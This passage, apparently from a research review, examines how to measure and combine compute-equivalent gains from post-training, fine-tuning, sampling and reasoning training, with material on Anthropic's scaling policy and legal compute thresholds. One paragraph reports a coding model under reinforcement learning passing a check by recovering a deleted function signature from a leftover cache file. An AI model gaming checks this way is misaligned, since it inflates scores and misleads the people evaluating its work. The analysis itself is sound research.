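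Eli and Joel expressed this overlap as an exponent on the smaller gain. An exponent of 1 means that the gains multiply in full, and 0 means that the smaller one adds nothing. In the 14-point example, the exponent is 0.4. They guessed an exponent for most enhancements and kept a running total within each of five categories. For methods of choosing among several answers, the total grew like this:

| Enhancement | CEG on the average task | Exponent | Running total |
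|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier choosing among 100 answers | 20 | – | 20 |
| AlphaCode's six techniques | 3 | 0.1 | 22 |
| Majority voting | 1.5 | 0.9 | 32 |
| Process instead of outcome supervision | 5 | 1 | 161 |

The last gain, from process supervision, is multiplied in full because the original experiment measured it against an ordinary verifier. But the verifier's gain was measured on GSM8K and the process-supervision gain on MATH, so no single test supports the combined hundredfold gain.

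To combine the categories, they sorted the five totals from largest to smallest, C₀ to C₄, and calculated

total CEG = C₀ × C₁^M × C₂^(M²) × C₃^(M³) × C₄^(M⁴),

with M = 0.6. The formula ensures that the total is never below the best single category and that each further category adds less. Applied to their final category totals, from October 2023, it gives these contributions:

| Category | CEG | Exponent | Contribution to the total |
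|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning data | 169 | 1 | 169× |
| Choosing among answers | 161 | 0.6 | 21× |
| Prompting | 45 | 0.36 | 3.9× |
| Scaffolds | 44 | 0.216 | 2.3× |
| Tools | 16 | 0.13 | 1.4× |

The product is about 45,000, or 10^4.7. In this formula a category's exponent depends only on its rank. Tools rank last, so the calculation treats them as overlapping most with everything else, although a browser can supply facts that voting and prompting cannot. The dispute over scaffolds hardly affects the result, since the total would still be about 26,000 with no gain from scaffolds.

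The choice of M matters far more. The totals below are calculated from the same category figures, while the last column gives the published trends.

| M | Total CEG | Total CEG with 38 for fine-tuning data | Published trend, OOMs per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1,200 | 800 | 0.6 |
| 0.45 | 5,700 | 3,000 | 0.8 |
| 0.6 | 45,000 | 19,000 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 2.4 million | 760,000 | 1.6 |
| 1 (plain product) | 860 million | 190 million | – |

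The third column corrects for a gap in the published table. The running total for fine-tuning data jumps from 30 to 134 at an enhancement with an exponent of 0, which should have added nothing. The table has probably lost an entry, because a note on that enhancement refers to better methods "above" but only InstructGPT is listed above it. The listed entries give a final fine-tuning figure of about 38 instead of 169. Using 38 more than halves the central total but changes the trend much less. From the first enhancement in May 2020 to October 2023, the central total rises by about 0.95 OOM per year with 169 and about 0.85 with 38.

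### How far to trust the total

Eli and Joel asked readers not to take the trend of 1 OOM per year too seriously, and a check of the totals supports their caution. If GPT-3's total CEG were 45,000, GPT-3 with the enhancements of 2023 would match a plain model trained with 1.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP, about 700 times the outside estimate of GPT-4's training compute. Even the smallest total in the table, 800, would put it at 12 times GPT-4's compute, which is hard to believe of a model from 2020.

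In discussing diminishing returns, they also thought it practically impossible that any enhancement would make GPT-2 as good as GPT-4 at competitive programming, which caps GPT-2's CEG on that task below 10,000. The sum has no such cap because it combines gains from models of very different sizes, and most of those gains were measured for one enhancement at a time. Gains may also change as models grow. According to Eli and Joel, OpenAI has said that GPT-4 benefits less from fine-tuning than GPT-3.5 does.

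Eli and Joel also did not apply their limit of 100 times the original inference compute to the total, although they wanted the best combination within it. The verifier and LATS each exceed the limit alone. If their increases in compute multiplied, a system using both would need more than 30,000 times the compute of a plain answer. Eli and Joel acknowledged that growing use of compute biased their trend upwards. They had probably also missed many enhancements, which biased it downwards, and they expected the errors to roughly cancel.

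There was almost no evidence on composability. The most encouraging result Eli and Joel cited was the mislabelled comparison of LATS with ReAct. In Gundlach and colleagues' later, better-controlled experiments on pre-training methods, the combined gain preserved about two-thirds of the orders of magnitude that full multiplication would have given. In Eli and Joel's formula, M = 0.6 preserves about half and M = 0.8 about 70%, so their range looks reasonable if post-training methods combine in the same way, which nobody had shown.

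### Raw performance or a common unit

By the end of the project, Eli and Joel tentatively recommended that future work forecast raw performance instead. They proposed keeping one base model fixed, running it on a set of benchmarks with every combination of enhancements, and extrapolating the scores. This would measure composability directly, without a baseline curve or an average task. For dangerous capabilities, they preferred benchmarks from the relevant domain.

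Eli and Joel had several objections to the CEG, including its sensitivity to flat baseline curves, but they were most concerned about long forecasts. The baseline is a hypothetical developer who scales up training but changes nothing else, which is easy to picture over one OOM. Over four OOMs, that developer would do badly, and the CEG of any enhancement would look enormous by comparison. If the developer may adjust the training method along the way, someone has to decide which adjustments count as new algorithms. Eli and Joel found no clear way to decide this, so they saw the CEG as most useful for small changes.

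There is still a case for using the CEG as a common unit for rough comparisons and for scheduling tests. Scores on different tests can't be added, and a score stops being informative once models get nearly everything right. Eli and Joel chose the CEG because dangerous capabilities are hard to extrapolate directly, while people have some experience of what a tenfold larger training run brings. A developer also has to schedule tests before knowing their results, and can base the schedule on compute because it knows the amount in advance. But none of this makes a sum of thirteen or more gains, each from a different experiment, any more reliable.

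### Post-training in forecasts of AI progress

Forecasters still needed a figure for post-training, and they mostly borrowed one or folded it into a broader trend. In *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the opening chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner divided progress into growth in physical compute, better algorithms for training base models, and "unhobbling", which covers reinforcement learning from human feedback, chain of thought, scaffolds, tools and longer contexts. He estimated about 0.5 OOM per year for each of the first two, but gave no figure for unhobbling, which he called the hardest to quantify. He therefore forecast 3 to 6 OOMs of effective compute in the four years after GPT-4, plus an unquantified gain from unhobbling.

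Aschenbrenner nevertheless judged unhobbling to be at least roughly as large as the other contributions, based on other people's measurements, including Epoch AI's typical range of 5 to 30 and METR's agent tests. He also cited the finding that GPT-3.5 with a scaffold beat plain GPT-4 on HumanEval, which Kapoor and colleagues later failed to reproduce for LATS. Two of his other examples, InstructGPT on human preference and chain of thought on mathematics, are among the most favourable cases in the survey by Davidson and colleagues.

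The same chapter also converts longer thinking into pre-training compute. Models could then use hundreds of tokens coherently, and Aschenbrenner asked what would happen if they could use millions. In Jones's Hex experiments, about 1.2 OOMs of search replaced 1 OOM of training. Aschenbrenner suggested that 4 OOMs more inference might be worth about 3 OOMs of pre-training, roughly the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but only if language models behaved like the Hex agents. The estimate is doubtful even for Hex, because 4 OOMs is well beyond the range of search that Jones tested.

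In 2025 researchers debated whether AI systems that automate AI research could improve themselves rapidly on existing hardware. Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion* counts scaffolding as part of software progress, along with network design, training methods and data. A related analysis by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden relies mainly on how quickly the compute needed for a fixed level of performance has fallen. This measure can omit the value of a scaffold that lets a model do something no earlier system could, because there is no earlier compute requirement to compare with.

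*Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* collects estimates of how much of AI progress comes from software. The estimate on Epoch AI's website is 35%. Anson Ho, a researcher there, informally put it at about 50%, apparently because he thought post-training enhancements deserved more weight. If pre-training compute grows 4 to 5 times a year and makes up the rest of progress in both cases, moving from 35% to 50% adds about 0.3 OOM per year, or a factor of 2. That is well below Eli and Joel's factor of 10, and also below the lowest of their published trends, a factor of 4. The factor of 2 rests on one person's informal judgement, so it mainly shows how far apart reasonable guesses were.

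The same post found no good data on efficiency trends for agent benchmarks, where post-training should matter most. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* lists the rate of post-training progress among the big open problems. In November 2025 Ho and Parker Whitfill, also writing for Epoch AI, called for experiments because the debate about self-improving software rested on weaker data and assumptions than most people realised.

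Eli Lifland went on to work on forecasts at the AI Futures Project. Its *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) largely follows the earlier advice to forecast performance. It starts from METR's time horizon, the length of coding task, measured in human working time, that an AI agent can complete at a given success rate. The forecasters extrapolate this measure to the level at which AI could replace a project's whole coding staff, and use that to set the effective compute required. Growth in training compute and software efficiency then determines when developers reach that amount.

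This avoids adding up CEGs. METR tests finished agents, so the scores that the forecasters extrapolate already include gains from fine-tuning and scaffolds. However, the extrapolation can't separate the effects of post-training from those of pre-training. It assumes that whatever mix produced the past trend will have a similar effect in future. It also can't predict how much a model released today would gain if its weights never changed, which was Eli and Joel's original question. The forecasters also say that only some of their parameters have an empirical basis and that the rest are intuitive guesses.

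### Anthropic's safety margins

A company that tests for dangerous capabilities has to decide how much a model may improve before the next test. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) committed to testing after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even during a training run. It also committed to testing every three months, to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. It designed the tests to give early warning, and aimed for a sixfold buffer in effective compute between the warning and the level of real concern.

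In the worst case, a model passes the warning level just after one test and has grown almost fourfold by the next. That leaves a 1.5-fold margin. At Eli and Joel's central rate, new enhancements would use up this margin in about two months if no scheduled test intervened. The table shows what their range of trends implies for longer periods.

| Time since the last test or release | 0.6 OOM per year | 1 OOM per year | 1.6 OOMs per year |
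|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.4× | 1.8× | 2.5× |
| 6 months | 2× | 3.2× | 6.3× |
| 1 year | 4× | 10× | 40× |
| 2 years | 16× | 100× | 1,600× |

The figures for one and two years are probably too high, for the same reasons as the total. Still, they show why a safety margin that works for a regularly tested model would be too small for one whose parameters are public. Anthropic also required its tests to use close to its best methods of drawing out a model's abilities, so the margin had to cover only later improvements.

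Measuring effective compute was harder than setting a trigger. The 2023 definition covered improvements in fine-tuning as well as pre-training, but Anthropic planned to track it with measures such as the loss on a test set, which reflects neither reinforcement learning nor scaffolds. In an October 2024 review of the first year, Anthropic reported that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold buffer, because it could not confidently predict the buffer with its techniques. Some of its tests had also left out basic methods such as chain of thought or choosing the best of several answers. Anthropic judged the risk from both problems to be low.

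Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still used the fourfold trigger. It required a full assessment if a model had gained a factor of 4 in effective compute on automated tests in risky domains, or if six months of improvements in fine-tuning and other methods had accumulated. Anthropic counted these improvements in calendar time because it had no metric for their effect. At Eli and Joel's central rate, six months is worth a factor of 3.2, close to the fourfold trigger, but their range runs from 2 to 6.3. A calendar rule has the advantage that developers can apply it without first settling the rate.

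Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. Under version 3.4 (2026), the company publishes a risk report every three to six months. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model it considers "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed. The timing rules don't set a compute multiple, so the company decides whether this analysis is due by judging the whole model, including its post-training.

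Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research still uses a form of effective compute. Part of the threshold is a doubling in the rate of progress. Anthropic gives the example of a year in which compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold, for an "effective scaleup" of 9. Doubling that rate would mean two years' progress in one, or a factor of 81. The example has no separate term for post-training.

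### Legal thresholds

Governments have used training compute to decide which models need extra scrutiny. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. According to Epoch AI, the usual way to count this compute is to add pre-training and post-training together, as the Biden administration's now-defunct executive order did.

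Such a sum counts the compute used for an enhancement, not the capability it adds. Suppose a developer trains a model with 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP and then fine-tunes it with 1% as much compute, for a CEG of 5 on some task. On that task, the model now matches one trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, three times the European threshold. The legal total has risen only to 6.06 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A scaffold or a better prompt would not change the total.

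The sum also leaves out some of the compute that shapes a model. In distillation, a small model learns to imitate a larger one's outputs, and Epoch AI notes that current policies typically count only the small model's own training. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's performance with about 3% of the compute. The AI Act counts the compute used to generate training text with other models, but the executive order did not. Generating such text for Microsoft's phi-4 took about a quarter of the pre-training budget. Regulators also leave out the compute used to build the reward models that guide reinforcement learning.

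Regulators could account for better pre-training by lowering the threshold from time to time, but post-training is harder to correct for because its gains differ so much between tasks and models. A legal multiplier of 5 would be too small for some enhancements and far too large for others. It would also bring many more models under the rules. Even without a multiplier, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected that the number of notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP would grow from 10 by 2026 to more than 200 by 2030.

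Epoch AI does not conclude that regulators should abandon compute thresholds. Developers decide roughly how much compute to use before training starts, auditors can check the amount afterwards, and it is comparable between companies. The most capable models will probably keep coming from the developers that spend the most on compute. Regulators can therefore use a threshold to pick out models for closer examination, provided they then test what those models can do with good tools and scaffolds. Epoch AI also suggests regulating applications or whole organisations. That would help where one company trains a model and another builds the agent around it, since a rule about training compute applies only to the first company.

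## Counting the cost of inference, from 2024

Legal thresholds count only training compute, and so does the compute-equivalent gain (CEG). Suppose an enhancement has a CEG of 10 but multiplies the compute for every answer by 100. A developer could get the same test score without the enhancement by using ten times as much training compute. If that training were compute-optimal, the model would have about 3.2 times as many parameters and so use about 3.2 times as much compute per answer. The enhanced model would therefore use about 30 times as much compute per answer as the larger one.

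How much that matters depends on how many answers the model gives. By a rule of thumb Epoch AI published in 2023, a single inference takes about the square root of the training compute, or 10¹² FLOP for a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP. But over a model's lifetime, inference often uses far more compute than training. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (Sardana, Doubov and Frankle, 2023) counts training and inference compute together, but only for models that answer each question once. Later studies also counted the extra inference that some methods use to improve answers.

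### Search and revision on mathematics problems

Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters*, asked whether a fixed amount of compute is better used on inference or on a larger model. They tested PaLM 2-S\*, a Google model, on 500 competition problems from the MATH benchmark. Their method of accounting for compute still applies, though the model is long out of date.

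They began with search against a verifier that scores each step of a solution. They trained the verifier without human labels, by having the model continue from each step many times and estimating how often that step led to the right answer. In the simplest method, the model writes complete solutions, and the system adds up the scores of all solutions with the same final answer and submits the answer with the highest total. Beam search uses the scores while the solutions are still being written. It might generate 16 opening steps, keep the four with the highest scores, write four continuations of each, and repeat until the solutions are complete. Lookahead search also writes a few steps ahead before scoring each step, which takes more compute.

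Beam search did best on small compute budgets, but on large ones it often did worse than choosing among complete solutions. Lookahead search, the most thorough method, generally did worst for the compute it used. Snell and colleagues blamed errors in the verifier, because a stronger search is more likely to find wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly. Some of the selected solutions ended in repetitive steps with little content, and others were only one or two steps long.

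They also fine-tuned the model to revise its answers, using examples with up to four wrong answers followed by a correct one. A series of revisions did slightly better than the same number of independent attempts. But the model turned about 38% of its correct answers into wrong ones, so the system still needed a verifier or a vote to choose among the attempts.

The best method depended on how hard the question was for the model. Snell and colleagues estimated difficulty from 2,048 attempts per question and sorted the questions into five groups. On the easiest questions, beam search made results worse as the budget grew, and spending the whole budget on revisions worked best. On harder ones, beam search helped, and so did mixing revisions with fresh attempts. No method made much progress on the hardest group. Choosing the method by difficulty gave better results than independent sampling while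 using as little as a quarter of the compute, for example 64 attempts instead of 256.

The fourfold saving leaves out the compute used to estimate difficulty, which took 2,048 attempts per question, eight times the largest budget in the search experiments. A system can save some compute without such an estimate by stopping when the verifier accepts an answer. In simulations on programming-contest problems, *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) found that this used 5–25% less compute for about the same success rate.

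### An equal budget for a small and a large model

Snell and colleagues then compared the small model with one about 14 times larger that answered each question once. For a fair comparison, both options must use the same total compute over the model's lifetime. Let the small model have N parameters and the large one MN. A developer trains both on Dp tokens, and users need Di tokens of ordinary answers over the model's lifetime. The large model takes

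6MN·Dp + 2MN·Di

operations in total. If the small model may use k times its normal inference, it takes

6N·Dp + 2N·k·Di.

Setting the totals equal and dividing by 2N·Di gives

k = M + 3(Dp/Di)(M − 1).

The first term is M because every answer from the large model takes M times as much compute. The second term is the compute saved in training, spread over all the answers, so it shrinks as the model gets more use.

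The middle column below applies this rule to M = 14. In the last column, calculated for comparison, the larger model also gets 14 times the training compute, but it is split evenly between parameters and data. That model is only 3.7 times as large, so the first term becomes √14.

| Lifetime answer tokens per training token (Di/Dp) | k against a model 14 times larger, same data | k against a compute-optimal model with 14 times the compute |
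|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 404 | 394 |
| 0.16 | 258 | 247 |
| 0.79 | 63 | 53 |
| 1 | 53 | 43 |
| 10 | 18 | 7.6 |
| 22 | 16 | 5.5 |

For one-off use, inference can be increased almost without limit. A safety researcher who needs a million tokens of answers from a model trained on 10 trillion tokens could multiply its inference by about 390 million before training the larger model took less compute. In a mass-market product, this multiplier, k, falls towards 14, or towards 3.7 when the comparison is with the compute-optimal model. An enhancement that needs 100 attempts per answer is far above both limits.

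Snell and colleagues tested ratios of 0.16, 0.79 and 22. When the model was used little, extra inference beat the larger model on easy and medium questions, and sometimes on harder ones. The larger model generally won on the hardest questions, and it won on more of the easier ones as use grew. A single CEG for the whole benchmark would hide this variation, since the same enhancement outperformed a model more than 14 times larger on some questions and added almost nothing on others.

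Some of their choices favoured the small model. Training a larger model on the same data is not compute-optimal. If the small model had a good balance of parameters and data, then by the Chinchilla formula, a compute-optimal model could match the larger one's loss with only about 7.5 times the small model's compute. The small model also had a specially trained verifier or revision training, while the larger one gave a single answer without either. In this comparison, the researchers also used the correct answers to sort questions by difficulty, which a deployed system could not do.

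An enhancement that appears to add little inference compute can also waste it. Sukthanker and Cameron (2026), in *There Is No Free Loop*, studied models that pass each token through some of their layers twice. This adds no parameters, but every token takes about 1.25 to 1.29 times as much compute. They compared each looped model first with an identically trained model without the loop, then with the best way to spend the same inference compute without a loop, such as on longer answers. Of the three sizes they trained, from 0.8 to 9 billion parameters, only the smallest passed both tests.

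Even there, the looped model's lead depended on the baseline. The looped model scored 48% and the ordinary one 44%. Adding a rule that ends the reasoning shortly before the token limit, so that the model always gives an answer, raised the ordinary model's score to 54% without increasing compute per token. When both models used the rule and had equal compute, the looped model led by 57.3% to 54.8%. Comparing the looped model only with the ordinary model without the rule would have credited the loop with gains that the rule could also produce.

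Methods that use equal compute can also differ in waiting time. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling* that many short answers in parallel could reach the same accuracy 1.6 times faster than one long answer, although the long answer was more efficient per token.

### Lifetime use

Under the equal-budget rule, an enhancement with a CEG of 10 that uses 100 times the inference (k = 100) breaks even with a model ten times larger trained on the same data when Di is 0.3 times Dp. Against a compute-optimal model with ten times the compute, it breaks even when Di is 0.28 times Dp.

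A large service can pass that point quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*, OpenAI was generating about 100 billion tokens a day in early 2024, when developers trained leading models on roughly 10 trillion tokens. If one model had served all that demand, in a month it would have generated 0.3 times as many tokens as it was trained on. After that, the larger model would have used less compute in total.

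At the break-even point, a compromise can be better than either extreme. Take the small model's training run as one unit of compute. Its ordinary lifetime answers then take 0.1 units, and the options look like this:

| Option | Training | Inference | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, 100 times the inference | 1 | 10 | 11 |
| Model 10 times larger, ordinary answers | 10 | 1 | 11 |
| Model 3.2 times larger, 10 times the inference | 3.2 | 3.2 | 6.3 |

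The last row assumes that the exchange rate between training and inference stays constant, so that all three systems perform equally well. If it does, the compromise nearly halves the total.

Epoch AI generalised this argument. Suppose β OOMs of training compute can replace α OOMs of inference compute at the same performance. If a developer uses T compute for training and I for inference, a small trade between them at constant performance changes T and I in opposite directions, by amounts proportional to βT and αI. Total compute is lowest when these amounts are equal, so training should take a share α/(α + β) of the total. That share is half if one OOM of training replaces one of inference, and two-thirds if it replaces two.

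The shares of spending that go to training and inference depend only weakly on the exchange rate between them. One should exceed the other tenfold only if the rate is about ten to one, and Villalobos and Atkinson found rates much closer to even. Epoch AI therefore expected developers to spend similar amounts on each. The argument assumes that developers can predict demand and that the trade-off still holds around the amounts they use. A developer with a popular service and no remaining ways to cut inference could still spend far more on inference than on training.

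### Verifiers that accept wrong answers

An equal budget helps the small model only if extra attempts keep improving its answers. With a reliable verifier, enough attempts will eventually yield a correct answer to any problem the model can sometimes solve, but an imperfect verifier limits accuracy no matter how many samples the model generates.

Suppose a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, and its verifier accepts a fraction τ of correct answers and f of wrong ones. Each attempt then yields an accepted correct answer with probability a = τp, and an accepted answer of either kind with probability s = τp + f(1 − p). If the system makes n attempts and submits one of the accepted answers at random, Iyengar shows that it succeeds with probability

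(a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)ⁿ).

The second factor is the chance that the verifier accepts at least one attempt. It approaches 1 as n grows, so the product rises toward a ceiling of a/s, the share of accepted answers that are correct. With p = 0.13, τ = 1 and f = 0.25, the ceiling is 37%. Five attempts already give 33%, so further attempts can add only about 4 percentage points.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, used this kind of ceiling to argue that repeated sampling cannot always bring a weak model up to the level of a strong one. If the strong model's single answers are right more often than the weak model's accepted answers, the weak model can't catch up at any inference budget, so the CEG stays below the compute ratio between the two models.

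They tested this on HumanEval and on MBPP, another set of short programming problems. They used the original tests as the verifier and much larger sets, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, to check whether a program was really correct. Most models made at least 200 attempts at each HumanEval problem and 50 at each MBPP problem. One problem was to write a function that returns only the positive numbers in a list. A program that also rounded those numbers down passed the original tests, which contained only whole numbers, but failed on decimals.

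Weaker models' accepted programs were wrong more often, and several models had ceilings below GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy. Much of this came from problems whose tests were poor. On 70 of 150 HumanEval problems, fewer than 90% of accepted programs were correct. The result qualifies earlier work by Kapoor and colleagues, in which simple repeated attempts matched elaborate agents on HumanEval. Stroebl and colleagues say their findings weaken support for using such attempts to raise accuracy.

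More attempts can even make results worse when wrong answers do harm. In a simplified model based on Llama 3.1 8B, 58% of problems are easy, with an 87% chance of success per attempt, and the rest are hard, with a 13% chance. The verifier accepts every correct program and a quarter of wrong ones. Nearly all the easy problems are settled after one or two attempts, so later attempts go mostly to hard problems, where an accepted program is more likely wrong than right. Accuracy would still rise from 56% with one attempt to about 72% with unlimited attempts. But if the harm from a wrong program equals the benefit from a correct one, the third attempt already does more harm than good. In the experiments, when the harm from a wrong program was set at four times the benefit from a correct one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models plotted.

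Iyengar's later measurements are consistent with the finding about weaker models because they concern a different quantity. They give the share of wrong HumanEval programs that pass the original tests, which rises with ability, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. Stroebl and colleagues measured the share of accepted programs that are wrong. Suppose a strong model writes 90 correct programs out of 100, and 31% of its ten wrong ones pass. Only about 3% of its accepted programs are then wrong. If a weak model writes ten correct programs out of 100, and 1.5% of its 90 wrong ones pass, about 12% of its accepted programs are wrong.

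Pass@k counts a question as solved if any attempt is correct, which assumes a perfect verifier, so a CEG based on it can be far too high. On MATH problems, Llama-3-8B produced at least one correct answer to 98% of the questions over thousands of attempts, but accuracy stayed near 43% when the most common answer was chosen. Estimating pass@k from the average success rate also overstates the benefit of repeated attempts. The model was right on 27% of single attempts, which would give 96% after ten attempts if every question were equally hard. The actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 questions.

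Adding more checks does not reliably fix this. In Iyengar's data on a different set of 500 MATH problems, a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of eight AI judges, so using the majority of nine judgements instead of a single one changed accuracy by less than half a point. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions where the judges' errors overlapped less, it raised accuracy by 1 to 5 points. *Verification Trap* (2026) reports a similar problem with programming tasks that contain a false premise. On HumanEval+, raising the number of model-written tests from 5 to 30 barely reduced how often the system failed to select an available correct program, apparently because the false premise had also affected the tests.

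The ceiling disappears when the verifier never accepts a wrong answer. Stroebl and colleagues give the example of a proof checker, a program that accepts a formal mathematical proof only if every step is valid. It may reject or fail to finish checking some correct proofs, but the system can usually make more attempts. The only limits are then compute and whether the model ever produces a correct proof. In *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge*, Halder and Pehlevan (2026) found the same contrast in a simple statistical model. The error fell with the inverse square of the number of samples when the judge was perfect, but more samples eventually raised it when the judge was poor enough.

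Other verifiers can improve. *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* (2026) uses a model to search for inputs that distinguish between candidate programs. The search found a wrong program that had passed the benchmark's own tests. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) reports that a judging model chooses better on long agent tasks when it gives finer scores, repeats its evaluation and judges separate criteria. Some errors in software tests matter more than others. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) audited tests for coding agents and found 28 defects. Twenty-four caused the tests to reject correct work, which more attempts can often make up for, but two let incorrect work through.

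Better checking also takes compute, which belongs in the budget. In *Pareto Optimal Code Generation* (2025), a quick filter followed by a ranking model processed programs 11.6 times faster than full test suites, but with 8.3% lower accuracy. Snell and colleagues counted only generated answers in their budgets, not the compute used by the verifier.

### Training a model for repeated sampling

All these comparisons start from a model that somebody has already trained. A developer who knows in advance that users will sample many answers may want to train a different one. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, looked for the best combination of model size N, training tokens D and number of samples k. They extended the Chinchilla formula to

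L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + G/k^γ.

Here L is based on the chance of at least one correct answer in k attempts, and the last term shrinks as k increases. With the training budget fixed at 6ND and the inference budget per token at 2Nk, the number of samples is inversely proportional to the model's size, and the last term becomes G(2N/C)^γ, where C is the inference budget. A larger model still makes better individual attempts but gets fewer of them, so the best choice shifts towards a smaller model trained on more data.

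They fitted the formula to 106 models with 5 million to 901 million parameters. A second method, which predicts accuracy directly and accounts for differences in question difficulty, also favoured small models trained for much longer than Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter. They then refitted the formulas without the 21 most heavily trained models and predicted those models' results. The average error was 2.8% for the first method and 8.4% for the second, and both methods were somewhat too optimistic.

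The table compares models with the same training compute, 2.56 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, and the same inference budget. The numbers of samples and tokens are calculated from these budgets.

| Task | Small model trained for longer | Best model from the standard range |
|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 49.9% (37M parameters, 27 samples) | 27.3% (455M, about 2 samples) |
| Simple arithmetic reasoning | 57.9% (37M, 27 samples) | 18.4% (901M, 1 sample) |
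| Simple knowledge | 14.6% (84M, 12 samples) | 5.8% (901M, 1 sample) |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 0.14% (149M, about 7 samples) | 0.07% (611M, about 2 samples) |

The small models scored higher on all eight tasks, though some scores were so low that the difference matters little in practice. LAMBADA gives the fairest comparison because the 455-million-parameter model had about 21 training tokens per parameter, close to Chinchilla's recommendation. The 901-million-parameter model had only about five, so part of its deficit probably comes from having too few training tokens for its size. The 37-million-parameter model had about 3,100 tokens per parameter.

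These results complicate the CEG's baseline curve, which assumes compute-optimal training, because the optimal model depends on how many samples the developer expects to use. On LAMBADA, adding samples to a model designed for single answers would understate what the same training compute can achieve with sampling. Starting from the 37-million-parameter model could overstate the gain from sampling, because its single answers may be poor for its training compute. A CEG for repeated sampling therefore needs to be reported with the inference budget for which each model was trained.

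The baseline may not even rise steadily. When Roberts and colleagues held the inference budget fixed, performance under the standard Chinchilla recipe sometimes fell as training compute increased, because the budget allowed fewer samples from larger models. The same score could then correspond to two amounts of training compute, leaving C′ ambiguous. Performance under their own recipe improved steadily because they chose model size and the number of samples together.

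Small models were still the better choice after fine-tuning on three tasks. On SciQ, a set of science questions, the best small model scored 56.1% and the standard one 29.0%, with the same budgets as before. When training penalized only errors in the answers, the gap narrowed to 66.8% against 57.6%. Fine-tuning made the recommended models somewhat less extreme, which fits earlier evidence that models trained on very large amounts of data for their size are harder to fine-tune.

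How far this applies to leading models is uncertain. The forecasts run to 10²⁵ FLOP, about 400,000 times the largest training run in the experiments. They also count any correct sample as a success. With an imperfect verifier, small models would often have a lower maximum success rate, which should shift the best choice back towards larger models.

The inference budget in these experiments also covers a single use, not the model's lifetime. A product developer would want to minimise total compute, 6ND + 2Nk·Di, for a given quality. Heavy use makes a large model expensive to run even when each user gets one answer, which is why many developers already train small models far past the Chinchilla ratio.

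## The value of reasoning training, 2025

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which it had trained to reason at length before answering. Until then, developers had mostly used extra inference compute to sample many answers or search with a verifier. o1 used it to produce one long answer, as it had been trained to do. Its improvement over older models therefore required extra compute, both once in training and again at every use. Researchers spent much of 2025 trying to estimate how much pre-training would have produced the same improvement, and how much of the improvement depended on the extra inference.

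### Learning from checked answers

Reasoning training is reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics questions with numerical answers or coding tasks with tests. In a common method called GRPO, the model writes a group of answers to the same problem, and each answer gets a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. GRPO then scores each answer by subtracting the group's average reward from its reward and dividing by the standard deviation. If two of eight answers are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer scores +1.7 and each wrong one −0.6. Training then makes the tokens in the right answers more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

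A model can learn to reason without being shown how. If it is right more often when it checks a step or tries a second approach, training makes it do so more often, and its answers grow longer.

Training also rewards any other way of passing the check. In one task described in Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* (2026), a coding model had to rebuild a feature deleted from a program. It recovered a deleted function signature from a leftover cache file. If a benchmark has similar loopholes, tricks like this raise the score and therefore the compute-equivalent gain (CEG).

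### Inverting a benchmark curve

In August 2025 Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI estimated how much more pre-training compute GPT-4o, the likely base of o1, would have needed to match o1. They fitted a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, to the scores and training compute of OpenAI's GPT models. They then found the compute at which the curve reaches o1's score and divided it by GPT-4o's training compute.

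For a multiple-choice test, a curve of this kind can be written as

p = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−k(log₁₀ C − m))),

where p is the score, c is the score from guessing, C is training compute, k is the steepness and m sets the midpoint. Solving for the compute C′ that matches a reasoning model's score p\* gives

log₁₀ C′ = m + (1/k) × ln((p\* − c) / (1 − p\*)).

In a made-up example, a test has four options per question, so c = 0.25, with k = 1.5 and m = 25.5. A base model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP should score 49%. If its reasoning version scores 75%, C′ is 9.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the CEG is 9.2.

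The real estimate for o1 on the science questions of GPQA Diamond was about 9. Ho and Berg repeated the calculation on the hardest problems in MATH and on OTIS Mock AIME, which imitates the AIME, a difficult American mathematics contest. They also tried other reasoning models, including o1-preview and o3. Their estimates, together with those from a similar analysis of Anthropic's Claude models, ranged from 1 to 100 and centred near 10. That centre is within the range of 5 to 30 that Davidson and colleagues had called typical, but reasoning training helped on more kinds of test than most earlier enhancements.

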